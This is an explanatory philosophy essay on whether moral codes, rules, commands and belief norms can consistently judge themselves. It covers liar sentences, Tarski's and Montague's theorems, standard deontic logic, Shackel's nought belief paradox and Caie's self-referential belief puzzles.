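# Self-reference and liar-style paradoxes in moral codes: can a code consistently judge itself?

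## What it means for a moral code to judge itself

A moral code is a set of claims or rules about what is required, permitted or wrong, together with whatever follows from them. Most of a code concerns conduct, such as lying or theft, but some codes also contain claims about themselves, for instance that their rules are correct or that they override every other code. Self-application means using a rule or code to judge itself. Logicians have known since antiquity that a sentence about its own truth can produce a contradiction, and philosophers, logicians and legal theorists have asked whether norms can do the same.

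A very small code is enough to raise the question. In Plato's *Republic*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* recounts, Cephalus defines justice as speaking the truth and paying one's debts. Turn his definition into a list and add a line about the list:

1. Tell the truth.
2. Pay your debts.
3. Every rule on this list is correct.

Each rule can be read as a claim, such as "people ought to tell the truth", that is either correct or mistaken. Someone who accepts the list accepts rules 1 and 2 and, through rule 3, that both are correct. Rule 3 is on the list too, so she also accepts that rule 3 is correct.

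Socrates argues against Cephalus that a man should not return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind. If Socrates is right, rule 2 is mistaken as it stands, and so is rule 3. If rules 1 and 2 instead have no exceptions, the only rule left to check is rule 3, which is correct if every rule on the list is. No fact about debts or honesty bears on whether it is correct. The holder can accept or reject rule 3 without contradiction, since if she rejects it, it is the one mistaken rule on the list. Including rule 3 therefore gives the code no additional support.

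A more modest author might end the list instead with "At least one rule on this list is mistaken." If Socrates is right about the weapon, an earlier rule is mistaken, so this last rule is correct. If rules 1 and 2 are both correct, only the last rule could be mistaken, and it is mistaken if and only if it is correct.

### The liar sentence

The modest rule has then become a liar sentence, a sentence that says of itself that it is not true. To get from such a sentence to a contradiction one needs a principle about truth. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, gave the standard example: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The general form is

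"A" is true if and only if A,

where A can be any sentence. Tarski counted a definition of truth as adequate only if every equivalence of this form follows from it.

Now let L be the name of the sentence "L is not true".

1. By the truth principle, "L is not true" is true if and only if L is not true.
2. "L is not true" is the sentence L. So L is true if and only if L is not true.
3. L is either true or not true. If it is true, then by step 2 it is not true. If it is not true, then by step 2 it is true. Either way it is both.

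The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) splits the truth principle into "capture", which goes from A to "A is true", and "release", which goes from "A is true" to A. The liar argument about L, the sentence "L is not true", needs release if L is true and capture if it is not. One can answer the paradox of "this sentence is false" by holding that some sentences are neither true nor false. That does not by itself resolve the paradox for L, because a sentence that is neither is still not true.

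Self-reference alone does not create a paradox. "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true. The truth-teller, "this sentence is true", is odder, because we can assume that it is true or that it is not true without contradiction, and nothing else could settle the matter. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, called a sentence grounded if we can trace its truth or falsity back to facts that do not involve the notion of truth. The five-word sentence is grounded because its truth depends on a word count, while the truth-teller depends only on itself. Cephalus's rule 3 is grounded and mistaken if rule 2 is mistaken, but it is a truth-teller if rules 1 and 2 are correct.

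The same words can be harmless or paradoxical depending on the facts, and Kripke showed that this holds even for ordinary speech. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Normally one would check this by going through Nixon's assertions. But suppose that they are evenly split between true and false except for one, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", and that Jones has said nothing else about Watergate. Then Jones's claim is true if and only if it is false, and so is Nixon's. Kripke concluded that no test of grammar or meaning could filter out the paradoxical sentences and keep the good ones. A committee drafting a moral code would have the same problem if it tried to keep liar sentences out, because it could not know whether the modest clause is safe without knowing whether the rest of the code is correct.

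### Self-reference without the words "this sentence"

Banning "this sentence" and similar phrases would still leave many liar paradoxes possible. Two speakers can create one together if Max says only that Agnes's claim is true and Agnes says only that Max's claim is not true. People can also refer to their own words by accident. The philosopher Charles Parsons imagined someone who writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without noticing that the room is room 101.

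Even a careful author who avoids loops and accidents has quotation marks, and these are sufficient. Velleman (2007), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, explained the device, which the philosopher W. V. Quine devised. With slightly different wording it runs like this. Take the phrase "has two words" and put its own quotation in front of it:

"has two words" has two words.

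This is false, because the phrase has three words. One can report the failure without repeating the sentence:

"has two words" forms a falsehood with its own quotation in front.

That report is true. Now make the same report about the phrase that did the reporting:

"forms a falsehood with its own quotation in front" forms a falsehood with its own quotation in front.

The last sentence describes the result of taking a certain phrase and putting its quotation in front of it. That result is the last sentence itself, so it describes itself as false without using the word "this".

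MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference*, a set of logic lecture notes, generalises the liar construction from falsehood to any property P. Replacing "a falsehood" with "an unacceptable claim" gives a sentence that is true if and only if it is an unacceptable claim.

Logicians know the exact version as the diagonal lemma. Take any theory that includes elementary arithmetic, and any property φ that its language can express. Then there is a sentence ψ for which the theory proves

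ψ ↔ φ("ψ"),

that is, ψ holds if and only if the sentence ψ has the property φ. Numbers do the work of quotation marks here. The logician assigns a code number to each sentence, and putting a phrase's quotation in front of it becomes a calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) points out that ψ does not strictly refer to itself, since the lemma gives only an equivalence. The proofs need nothing more. With "not true" for φ the lemma gives a formal liar sentence, and Tarski's theorem follows: any theory that contains elementary arithmetic and every instance of the truth principle is inconsistent. With "not provable" for φ, the same method leads to Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of proof. In Kripke's judgement, Gödel's work made self-referential sentences "as incontestably legitimate as arithmetic itself".

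An effective ban on self-reference would have to prevent a code's writers from naming and describing sentences. It would also rule out some useful norms that have to mention themselves. David Miller, in *Truths ancient and modern*, cites the condition of sale in many British paperbacks. It forbids the buyer to resell the book in a different binding, or to resell it without imposing a similar condition, "including this condition", on the next buyer. Without those three words, the buyer could sell the book to a friend on the sole condition that she not rebind it. She could then sell it back to him without conditions, and he could bind it as he liked.

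### Four things people mean by "inconsistent"

Someone who calls a moral code inconsistent may mean any of four things. The liar argument directly concerns only one of them, contradiction.

A code contradicts itself when it implies both a claim and its denial. Suppose a code holds that every promise binds and also that promises made under threat do not. If Ana has promised money to a man threatening her with a knife, the code implies both that she ought to pay him and that it is not the case that she ought to pay him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* sets out a short argument that, in classical logic, any claim follows from a contradiction. "Ana ought to pay" implies "Ana ought to pay or torture is permissible", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. Since the code also denies that Ana ought to pay, it follows that torture is permissible. The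 same argument works for any other claim, so a code with one contradiction about one promise gives no guidance on anything, unless its holder changes the logic.

A moral conflict consists of two requirements that one person cannot both meet. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student felt bound to fight and equally bound to stay with his mother, who had no other consolation. His conflict need not be a contradiction. A contradiction would require both "he ought to go" and "it is not the case that he ought to go", and nothing in his situation implies the second. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed in 1980 that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone can obey all of them in all circumstances. The student's two rules pass this test, since the war might never have happened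 and he could then have obeyed both. This is a fair test of rules, but passing it does not resolve the student's conflict.

Two further principles turn a conflict of duties into a contradiction. The first is that "ought" implies "can", and the second is that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. The second principle implies that the student ought to both fight and stay. The first then implies that he can do both, but he cannot. Philosophers who believe in real dilemmas therefore reject at least one of these principles. Bernard Williams rejected the one that combines two duties into one, and E. J. Lemmon rejected "ought implies can".

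A code is silent when it gives no verdict. Cephalus's two rules, for example, don't cover whether a passer-by must pull a stranger out of a river. Silence differs from permission, because a code that permits walking on does give a verdict. Thomas E. Hill, Jr. used "gaps" for cases in which a theory cannot determine, even in principle, what someone should do.

A code is self-undermining if following it correctly lowers confidence in it or leads to advice against it. For example, a village's code might have one rule, "On moral questions, believe what the elders believe," while the elders believe that adults ought to work out moral questions for themselves. A villager who obeys the rule will come to believe that it is mistaken. The code doesn't yet contradict itself, because the elders may be wrong, so the rule can require her to believe it is mistaken without being mistaken. If a second rule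 said that the elders never err about morals, the code would contradict itself, because it would imply that its first rule is mistaken.

### The standard logic of "ought"

Proving anything about moral codes requires a logic for the word "ought". The usual starting point is standard deontic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes as the most cited and studied system in the field. This system extends ordinary logic with an operator O, read "it ought to be that", and three principles.

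- O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If it ought to be that A brings B with it, and A ought to be, then B ought to be. Suppose I ought to visit Tom, and it ought to be that if I visit him I hand him Jane's letter. Then I ought to hand him the letter.
- OA → ¬O¬A. If something ought to be, then its opposite is not also something that ought to be.
- If A is a theorem, so is OA. Whatever logic alone can prove ought to be the case, for example that either it rains or it does not.

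Critics have disputed all three. The last sounds strange as a moral claim, and few philosophers defend it as one. Logicians keep it mostly because it gives the system convenient mathematical properties.

The second principle has the largest consequences for the four complaints. Suppose I have promised Jones to meet him now and promised Smith not to meet Jones now. If A is "I meet Jones now", then OA and O¬A both hold, which standard deontic logic treats as a contradiction. Dropping the second principle removes the contradiction, but the other two principles then make everything obligatory. The formula A → (¬A → B) is a logical truth for any B, so by the third principle it is obligatory. Applying the first principle with OA gives O(¬A → B), and applying it again with O¬A gives OB. Whether a code with clashing duties counts as inconsistent thus depends partly on which logic the person judging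 it has chosen.

Standard deontic logic also lacks a principle that holds for truth. "A is true" implies A, but OA does not, because people break their obligations. Nor does A imply OA, since many things happen that ought not to. "Ought" therefore has neither release nor capture in general, so replacing "true" with "ought to be the case" in the liar sentence does not reproduce the three-step argument. The diagonal lemma does not apply directly either, because it concerns predicates, which apply to names of sentences, whereas the operator O attaches to sentences themselves. To use the lemma, one must treat "ought" as a predicate, an ought-predicate. The third principle then still allows a restricted form of capture, in which one may conclude from a proof of A that A ought to be.

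## Rules, commands and beliefs that deny themselves

Standard deontic logic treats "people ought to pay their debts" as a claim that is true or false. "Pay your debts!" is not a claim, since nobody can sensibly reply "That's true" to it. Some philosophers think that moral rules resemble commands more than descriptions. If they are right, there is a quick argument that no liar can arise among norms. The liar argument depends on the equivalence "'A' is true if and only if A". Replacing A with a command gives "'Shut the door!' is true if and only if shut the door!", which is not a sentence. Capture and release, the two halves of the truth principle, therefore cannot be applied to commands.

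In the 1930s, the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen noticed that if commands are neither true nor false, it is hard to explain how we reason about norms. A valid argument is one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. By that standard, a command can be neither a premise nor a conclusion. Yet anyone who accepts "Keep your promises!" and has promised to feed the cat can work out "Feed the cat!" Jørgensen's dilemma is that we must either deny that this is an inference or explain how an inference can be valid when its premises and conclusion include commands that are neither true nor false.

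He and the German philosopher Walter Dubislav proposed a solution, which Hansen describes in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*. Their method replaces each command with a sentence describing what happens when someone carries it out, reasons from that sentence in the usual way, and turns the result back into a command. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross objected that "You post the letter" implies "You post the letter or burn it". The method therefore derives "Post the letter or burn it!" from "Post the letter!", and one can satisfy the derived command by burning the letter. Deontic logicians usually avoid commands altogether. Hansen notes that they tend to read OA as a true or false statement that an obligation exists.

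The strongest case against a normative liar separates norms from statements about norms. A legislator who issues a norm describes nothing, and a lawyer who later reports that the norm exists is making a separate statement, which is not about itself. On this view, norms that mention themselves look harmless, and the law contains many of them. Suber's *Other Selected Paradoxes and Reflexivities in Law* gives the example of a statute that requires hotels to display it in every room. A hotelier who reads it knows what to do. According to Hicks (1971), in *The Liar Paradox in Legal Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that a ban on self-reference should extend from statements to laws. Ross replied that the ban concerned meaning and so covered prescriptions too.

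The weakness in this case is that the liar argument does not need the word "true". It also works with any other status that has its own versions of capture and release. A rule can be in force, a command can be obeyed, and a belief can be one that somebody ought to hold. Whether a paradox follows depends on how each status behaves.

### Rules about their own force

Suppose a town's bylaws include this one:

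Rule 9. Rule 9 is not in force.

Release for rules is the principle that if a rule is in force, its content holds. For example, if a bylaw closing the park at dusk is in force, then the park is legally closed at dusk. Now assume that Rule 9, whose content is that Rule 9 is not in force, is in force. By release, it is not in force, which contradicts the assumption. So Rule 9 is not in force.

To complete the paradox, we would have to infer that Rule 9 is in force from the fact that it is not. Its content does hold, since it is not in force, but the inference also needs capture, the principle that a rule is in force if its content holds. Bylaws have no such principle. If a passer-by paints "The park closes at dusk" on the gate, and the council has in fact closed the park at dusk, the graffiti does not become a bylaw. People with authority bring rules into force by enacting them, so the content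 of Rule 9 can hold without the rule being in force.

The town's charter might provide, with no exceptions, that every rule the council passes is in force and that the content of every rule in force holds. If the council passed Rule 9 by the correct procedure, Rule 9 then both is and is not in force. This contradiction shows that no charter can consistently keep both provisions if the council can pass any rule. But courts often find that a vote failed to make law, so an exception for Rule 9 is fairly easy to accept. An exception to the truth principle is harder to accept, because the principle seems to be part of what "true" means.

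Legislators and judges have made rules similar to Rule 9. Suber (1999), in *Self-Reference in Law*, asks whether a sunset clause, which ends a statute on a set date, can end itself along with the rest. This creates no paradox, because the clause is in force until that date and not afterwards. A harder example comes from the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which announced in 1966 that it would treat its past decisions as normally but not always binding. Hicks saw a paradox in the unqualified version, "this House is never bound by its own decisions". If that ruling binds the House, then no ruling does, including that one, so it does not bind the House. No contradiction follows, because a ruling can be correct without being binding, so the House is free to change its mind again.

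Now take a rule that affirms itself:

Rule 10. Rule 10 is in force.

Capture and release both hold trivially for Rule 10, because its content is that it is in force. Like the truth-teller, we can consistently suppose that it holds or that it does not, and its content doesn't settle which. For an ordinary bylaw, the council's minutes would settle the matter. The question stays open only if a rule's authority rests entirely on its own content, and Suber mentions a case that comes close. In 1898 the House of Lords ruled that its precedents bound it, but that ruling had only the force of precedent behind it, so it was binding if and only if precedents were. In practice, the judges settled the question by following the ruling until 1966.

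In *Impossible Norms*, the legal philosopher Faroldi (2015) calls rules like Rule 9 impossible norms, meaning norms that defeat their own normativity. An impossible norm differs from a norm that makes some conduct impossible, as the rules of chess make it impossible to castle twice in a game, and from a conflict between two norms. His two examples are a norm that strips itself of force and the "deontic Epimenides" of the Italian philosopher Amedeo Conte, a norm that prescribes its own ineffectiveness. He also argues that there can be only one impossible norm of each type, because such a norm defeats the normativity that all norms of its type share, whatever its content. He compares this to the logical equivalence of all contradictions.

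Faroldi does not argue that any impossible norms exist, and his caution seems right given the argument about Rule 9. A proof that a rule cannot be in force shows that there is no such norm, just as a proof that a shape would be both round and square shows that there is no such shape. His counting argument seems weaker, because commands about their own obedience are all of one type but fail in more than one way.

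### Commands about their own obedience

A sergeant tells a private, "Disobey this command." If she obeys, she disobeys, because that is what he told her to do. If she disobeys, she does what he told her to do, so she obeys. She can therefore do neither. This would be a contradiction if everyone who receives a command had to obey or disobey it, but a private who sleeps through "Stand up!" neither obeys nor disobeys. An onlooker can consistently report that the sergeant gave his command and the private neither obeyed nor disobeyed it. We can likewise treat "this sentence is false" as neither true nor false.

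Suber discusses a version called the "imperative liar": "Do not obey this law." It is closer to the liar sentence L, "L is not true", and harder to dismiss. If a citizen neither obeys nor disobeys this law, then she does not obey it, which is what it demands. For a sentence, the corresponding step completes the paradox, because a sentence is true whenever things are as it describes. But obeying a command takes more than doing what it demands. A private who sleeps through "Keep quiet!" keeps quiet but does not obey, because the command played no part in her silence. So obedience has release, since anyone who obeys a command does what it demands, but it lacks capture, since someone can do what a command demands without obeying it. Everyone does what Suber's law demands, but nobody obeys it. Not obeying is the only option, so the law cannot be what leads anyone to take it.

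We can restore capture by defining a weaker term. Let "comply" mean doing what a command demands, for whatever reason, and let the sergeant say, "Do not comply with this command." The private now complies if and only if she does not comply, and the case of the sleeping private no longer avoids the contradiction. She complies exactly when the parallel sentence, in Dubislav and Jørgensen's sense, is true, so "comply" inherits capture from "true". The contradiction arises in describing the private, and the sergeant contradicts nothing by giving the command. But it does affect anyone who has to judge compliance, and any military code that orders punishment for all and only those who fail to comply.

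### The nought belief paradox

Some norms concern belief instead of conduct. Bernard Williams suggested in 1973 that belief aims at truth, and later philosophers turned this metaphor into the truth norm: you ought to believe a claim if and only if it is true. Under this norm, "you ought to believe it" has both capture (if a claim is true, you ought to believe it) and release (if you ought to believe a claim, it is true), unlike being in force or being obeyed.

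Shackel (2014), in *The Nought Belief Paradox*, argued that the truth norm contradicts itself. The argument works best with this claim:

N: It is not the case that you ought to believe N.

1. Suppose that N is true. Then it is not the case that you ought to believe N. But by the truth norm you ought to believe N, because it is true.
2. Suppose that N is not true. Then you ought to believe N. But by the truth norm you ought to believe only what is true, so N is true.

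Both suppositions fail. The truth norm covers every claim, so it covers N. This case involves no vote to declare void and no question about why anyone acted.

Shackel acknowledges that each half of the norm has critics. The half used in step 2, that you ought to believe a claim only if it is true, seems wrong for a juror with strong but misleading evidence, who surely ought to believe what her evidence supports. Shackel answers that writers on the aim of belief use "ought" differently. For them, truth is the standard that makes a state of mind a belief, and justification is a sign that a belief meets that standard. The half used in step 1, that you ought to believe whatever is true, seems to require beliefs about the number of blades of grass on a lawn. A defender can reply that the norm describes ideal believers, and that for finite minds it covers only the truths that matter to their practical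 situation. Shackel does not insist on these replies. He wants to show that the norm is defensible enough for a paradox to be interesting, and that the paradox would remain even if someone answered every other objection.

The half about believing all truths is the natural one to give up, but the existence of trivial truths is a poor reason to do so here. N is short, and anyone who has read this far can understand it and has reason to ask whether to believe it.

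### Choosing a weaker norm of belief

N is not quite the claim that Shackel used. His was closer to this:

F: You ought not to believe F.

Ghari and Kalantari (2020), in *On Shackel's Criticisms against the Normativity of Belief*, point out that "it is not the case that you ought to visit Tom" leaves you free to visit him, but "you ought not to visit Tom" does not. Shackel reasons that if F is not true then, by the truth norm, you ought not to believe F, which makes F true. But the norm implies only that it is not the case that you ought to believe F. Ghari and Kalantari construct a model in which the truth norm holds and F is false, so you may believe it or not. They agree that N contradicts the norm as Shackel states it, so the norm still leads to a paradox, but through N rather than F.

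Another option is to replace "ought" with "may", so that you may believe a claim if and only if it is true. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The Transparent Failure of Norms to Keep Up Standards of Belief*, consider this the most plausible version of the norm but deny that it can explain what its supporters want it to explain. N is now harmless, but F still leads to a contradiction. If F is true, you ought not to believe it, so you may not believe it, and by the norm it is not true. If F is not true, then by the norm you may not believe it, which is F itself, so F is true.

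Keeping only half of this norm, "believe only what is true", avoids the contradiction. Suppose again that F is not true. Then you ought not to believe F, but that is F itself, so F is true. The supposition therefore fails, which means that F is true and you ought not to believe it. This is odd, since you have just read a proof of F, but it is not a contradiction. The norm rules out false beliefs but does not guarantee that you may believe every truth.

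The table shows the outcome for both claims under each norm, assuming, as in standard deontic logic, that nobody both ought to believe something and ought not to believe it.

| Norm | N: "It is not the case that you ought to believe N" | F: "You ought not to believe F" |
|---|---|---|
| You ought to believe a claim if and only if it is true | Contradiction | False; you may believe it or not |
| You may believe a claim if and only if it is true | True; you may believe it but need not | Contradiction |
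| You may believe a claim only if it is true | True; you need not believe it | True; you ought not to believe it |

Raleigh, in *Belief Norms and Blindspots*, defends the norm in the bottom row. A blindspot is a claim that can be true but that a particular person cannot believe without some kind of error. Raleigh argues that blindspots do not undermine a norm that only prohibits, and that norms of truth and of evidence need not conflict if we distinguish objective from subjective norms. One could then say that you objectively ought not to believe F, even though your evidence, including a proof, supports it. That describes the reader's position consistently but leaves open whether to believe F.

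A second reply keeps both halves of the truth norm but changes the scope of "ought". Suppose that if you murder Fred, you ought to murder him gently. If you are going to murder him, it seems to follow that you ought to murder him gently, and hence that you ought to murder him. One way to block this is to let the "ought" govern the whole conditional, so that you ought to make it the case that, if you murder Fred, you do it gently. The truth norm could likewise require only that your beliefs match the truth, and then the truth of N would not imply that you ought to believe N. Shackel doubted that this would save the norm, because we must be able to detach an "ought" from a conditional under some conditions, but he had no proof.

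Ghari and Kalantari prove that in their logic the wide-scope norm is consistent with N and with F, even with an added principle that allows some detachment. Their logic is much weaker than standard deontic logic because it lacks the principle that whatever an obligation implies is also obligatory. Without that principle, "you ought to (believe N if N is true)" cannot be derived from "you ought to (believe N if and only if N is true)". If we restore the principle and allow detachment for N in both directions, the contradiction returns. If N is true, you ought to believe it, which N denies. If N is not true, you ought not to believe it, but the falsity of N means that you ought to. Whether the wide-scope norm avoids the contradiction therefore depends on how much detachment one accepts. Ghari and Kalantari call their conclusion modest and invite Shackel's defenders to propose a better logic.

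Shackel also considers the norm that you ought to believe a claim if and only if you know it. Let N be the claim that it is not true that you ought to believe N. If you know N, then N is true, so it is not true that you ought to believe it, and by the norm you do not know it. Hence you do not know N. By the norm again, it is not true that you ought to believe N, which is N itself. You have now derived N from the norm, so if you know the norm, you know N, but you have also proved that you don't. Shackel concludes that the norm might still be true, but that nobody who has followed the argument can know it. Ghari and Kalantari object that the argument needs a rule that people know every theorem, which no human being does. That objection seems too strong, since a reader who knows the norm has to follow only one short proof.

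### Believers who know their own minds

The word "ought" appears in N and F, but a similar puzzle arises without it. The medieval logician John Buridan and the contemporary philosopher Tyler Burge discussed sentences like this one:

B: Ann does not believe that B is true.

So far there is no paradox. If Ann believes B, she is mistaken, and if she does not, she misses a truth. Holliday and Pacuit (2016), in *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions*, identify two assumptions about Ann that lead to a contradiction in such cases. The first is that she is never wrong when she believes that she lacks a belief, and the second is that whenever she lacks a belief, she believes that she lacks it.

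Suppose Ann believes B, the claim that she does not believe B. She is never wrong about whether she believes B, so she does not believe it, which contradicts the supposition. She therefore does not believe B. But then she believes that she does not believe B, so she believes B.

Holliday and Pacuit argue that it should be possible to reason about someone who meets these conditions, even if no normal or rational believer does. They are answering the easy response that nobody knows her own mind so well.

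Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, uses such a person, called Alpha, to test norms of rationality. Alpha knows whether she believes the sentence "Alpha does not believe that this sentence is true", and she knows that it is true if and only if she does not believe it. Caie considers three norms:

- Consistency: do not believe both a claim and its denial.
- Evidence: believe whatever your evidence makes certain.
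- Possibility: someone who has been rational so far can always go on meeting the requirements of rationality.

If Alpha does not believe that the sentence is true, she knows that she does not, so her evidence makes it certain that it is true, and she ought to believe it. If she does believe it, her evidence makes it certain that it is not true, so she ought to believe that it is not true and, by Consistency, ought to stop believing that it is. Either way, she fails to believe as she ought. Evidence and Consistency alone would leave her in a conflict like that of Sartre's student. Adding Possibility turns the conflict into a contradiction, as adding "ought implies can" did in his case.

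Earl Conee rejected Evidence. Alpha has evidence for the sentence only while she does not believe it, and perhaps no one is obliged to believe something when believing it would destroy the evidence for it. Caie replies with a case that does not use Evidence. Let R be the proposition that Alpha does not believe R. Alpha knows her own mind, so if she does not believe R, she believes that she does not, which is to believe R. She therefore does believe R. She also believes that she believes R. That is the denial of R, so she violates Consistency. This reply depends on the assumption that R exists. Caie argues for it by pointing out that people can have beliefs about "the proposition expressed by the sentence on the blackboard", even if that sentence turns out to contain those words.

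Roy Sorensen, and later Andy Egan and Adam Elga, held that nobody can rationally take herself to be an "anti-expert", someone whose opinion on a question is bound to be wrong. Caie objects that Alpha can prove that she is one, and that this view would require her to ignore the proof, which he calls "ostrich rationality". In the dissertation he proposes that anyone who gives up classical logic because of the liar paradox should also give it up for statements about what Alpha believes.

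Caie later argued, more surprisingly, that rationality can call for incoherent degrees of belief, or credences. On the usual view, a person's credences in a claim and its denial should add up to 1. Let C be the claim "Alpha's credence in C is below 0.5". To score Alpha's credences in C and its denial, we count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, square each credence's distance from that value, and add the two squares. A lower score is better because it means her credences are closer to the truth.

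- If she gives 0.5 to C and 0.5 to its denial, C is false, and her score is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. No coherent pair of credences does better.
- If she gives 0.5 to C and 1 to its denial, C is still false, and her score is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25.

Alpha is more accurate if her credences add up to 1.5. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, describes Caie's criticism of another argument for coherence, which Bas van Fraassen based on calibration. Someone is calibrated if her credences match frequencies, so that, for example, 70 per cent of the claims to which she gives credence 0.7 are true. Caie's criticism again uses a claim about a person's own credence.

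I doubt that the accuracy argument establishes that Alpha ought to be incoherent.

With credence 0.5 in C, she knows that her credence is not below 0.5 and therefore that C is false, yet she goes on half-believing it. The score favours this because it counts the effect of her credence on the truth of C as a merit. People who think that credences should follow the evidence will reject this scoring, while those who think that accuracy is the whole point of belief will accept it. Field's *Embracing Incoherence* reaches Caie's conclusion without relying on self-reference, arguing that rationality sometimes requires a mismatch between people's beliefs about what they ought to believe and the rest of their beliefs.

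### Which moral codes are exposed

Someone who holds that moral claims are neither true nor false may still hope to escape the paradox about N. N is an ought-claim, so on this view it is not true, and the truth norm then implies that it is not the case that you ought to believe N. That conclusion is N itself, so she has to assert N while denying that it is true. She can do so consistently if asserting an ought-claim expresses an attitude rather than a belief.

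However, she will still want a word for agreeing with moral claims, such as "correct". She will call "people ought to pay their debts" correct exactly when she accepts that people ought to pay their debts, so "correct" obeys both capture and release. Suppose her code also contains the rule "You ought to accept a moral claim if and only if it is correct." The claim "It is not the case that you ought to accept this claim" then leads to the same contradiction as N, without using the word "true".

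The codes at risk are therefore those with a general standard that requires followers to accept all correct claims and only correct claims. Cephalus's two rules about honesty and debts contain no such standard, and neither do most bylaws and military orders. A code without this standard can still be at risk if it uses an ought-predicate, because formal proofs about "ought" reach contradictions from weaker principles than the truth norm. An author who wants a standard of acceptance can avoid the contradiction about N by writing "Accept only correct moral claims." But "You ought not to accept this claim" is then a correct moral claim that her followers ought not to accept.

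## Proofs that an "ought" able to describe itself leads to contradiction

The truth norm gives "ought" both capture and release, and few moral codes go that far. Tarski's theorem has the same limit, since it concerns predicates that satisfy every instance of the truth principle. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) points out that it does not exclude a predicate that satisfies only some instances. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that fewer such predicates are consistent than one might hope, and later theorems extended his method to notions that are less like truth.

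### Montague's theorem

Montague was interested in necessity and in ideal knowledge. Take a theory that includes elementary arithmetic, and let K be a predicate of its sentences, so that K(A) means that an ideal thinker knows A. Suppose that K meets two conditions:

- K(A) → A, for every sentence A. What she knows is true.
- If the theory proves A, it also proves K(A). She knows everything that the theory can prove.

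The first condition is release in full. The second is the small part of capture that covers only what the theory proves. Together they are inconsistent. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, gives a short proof along these lines. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence M equivalent to ¬K(M), the claim that she does not know M.

1. If K(M), then M, by release. But M is equivalent to ¬K(M), so if K(M), then ¬K(M). Hence ¬K(M).
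2. Since ¬K(M) is equivalent to M, the theory has now proved M.
3. By the second condition, K(M), which contradicts step 1.

The second condition restates for a predicate the third principle of standard deontic logic, that theorems ought to be the case. Montague's theorem would apply directly to "ought" if "ought" also satisfied the first condition. But "ought" does not satisfy it, because OA → A would mean that people always do what they ought to do.

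### A requirement that people meet requirements

A code that requires Ana to keep her promise does not imply that she will keep it. It does ask her to. The self-endorsement principle extends this to every claim:

O(O(A) → A)

In his notes on deontic logic, Gabriel Uzquiano calls the following principle "Utopia": it ought to be that, if A ought to be the case, then A is the case. One can accept it and still think our world is far from ideal, because the principle is only that the world ought to be ideal.

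The principle goes beyond standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. In standard deontic logic, A ought to be the case if A holds in every world that is acceptable by our world's standards. Self-endorsement adds that every acceptable world is also acceptable by its own standards, so everyone there does what they ought to do there.

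Some rules lack this feature. Suppose parents ought to set a bedtime of eight o'clock because their children will then be asleep by half past, which is early enough. In the acceptable worlds the children ought to be in bed at eight, but some are not, because the parents have built slack into the rule. It is harder to see why a basic moral requirement would contain slack. It would be strange for a moral code to hold that people ought to have a duty to give away a tenth of their income, but that giving a twentieth would be enough.

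The principle can also be derived from a definition that the logicians Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently proposed, on which "A ought to be the case" means "necessarily, if people meet all normative demands, then A". Suppose people meet all demands and A ought to be the case. By the definition, A must hold if people meet all demands, so A holds. Anyone who accepts the definition and agrees that whatever is necessary is true is therefore committed to self-endorsement.

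### The proof for "ought"

We now treat "ought" as a predicate O and add self-endorsement to the three principles of standard deontic logic. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D that is equivalent to ¬O(D), the claim that D is not obligatory.

1. O(O(D) → D). This is self-endorsement, applied to D.
2. "O(D) → D" implies ¬O(D). If O(D) held, then D would hold as well, and D is equivalent to ¬O(D).
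3. O(¬O(D)). This follows from steps 1 and 2 by closure: whatever provably follows from something that ought to be the case also ought to be the case.
4. O(D). This follows from step 3 by closure, because ¬O(D) is equivalent to D.
5. O(O(D)). Step 4 is a theorem, and theorems ought to be the case.

By step 5, it ought to be that D is obligatory, but by step 3, it ought to be that D is not obligatory. Together, these contradict the second principle, OA → ¬O¬A, which rules out conflicting requirements.

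The argument is easier to follow in terms of acceptable worlds, where everything obligatory is the case. If D were obligatory in such a world, D would be true there, and so D would not be obligatory there. D is therefore not obligatory in any acceptable world. But D is the statement that D is not obligatory, so D is true in every acceptable world, which makes it obligatory in ours. We proved this from the code's principles alone, and those principles also hold in the acceptable worlds, so D is obligatory there too, which is a contradiction.

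We cannot ignore D in classical logic, even though it has no practical content, because any claim would follow from a contradiction about D, just as it did from the contradiction about Ana's promise.

The proof uses a code under which people ought to do what it requires, a language that can describe its own sentences, and the standard logic of "ought". None of these is as strong as the truth norm. Each has critics, so the natural response is to ask what happens if we drop one.

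### Allowing moral dilemmas

Philosophers who believe in real moral dilemmas already reject OA → ¬O¬A. For them, steps 3 and 5 describe another dilemma, in which it ought to be that D is obligatory and it ought to be that D is not obligatory. Sartre's student faces a similar conflict between joining the war and staying with his mother.

This response implies that everything ought to be the case. Step 4 proves that D ought to be the case. D is equivalent to the denial of that claim, so D is false. The theory has now proved O(D) and disproved D, so it has refuted "O(D) → D". But by step 1, "O(D) → D" ought to be the case. Every claim follows from one that the theory has refuted, so by closure every claim ought to be the case. Ana ought to keep her promise and ought to break it, and people ought to torture one another.

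Such a code is consistent. If O applies to every sentence, then closure, self-endorsement and the rule about theorems all hold trivially, and D is false. But nobody could use the code, because it both requires and forbids every act.

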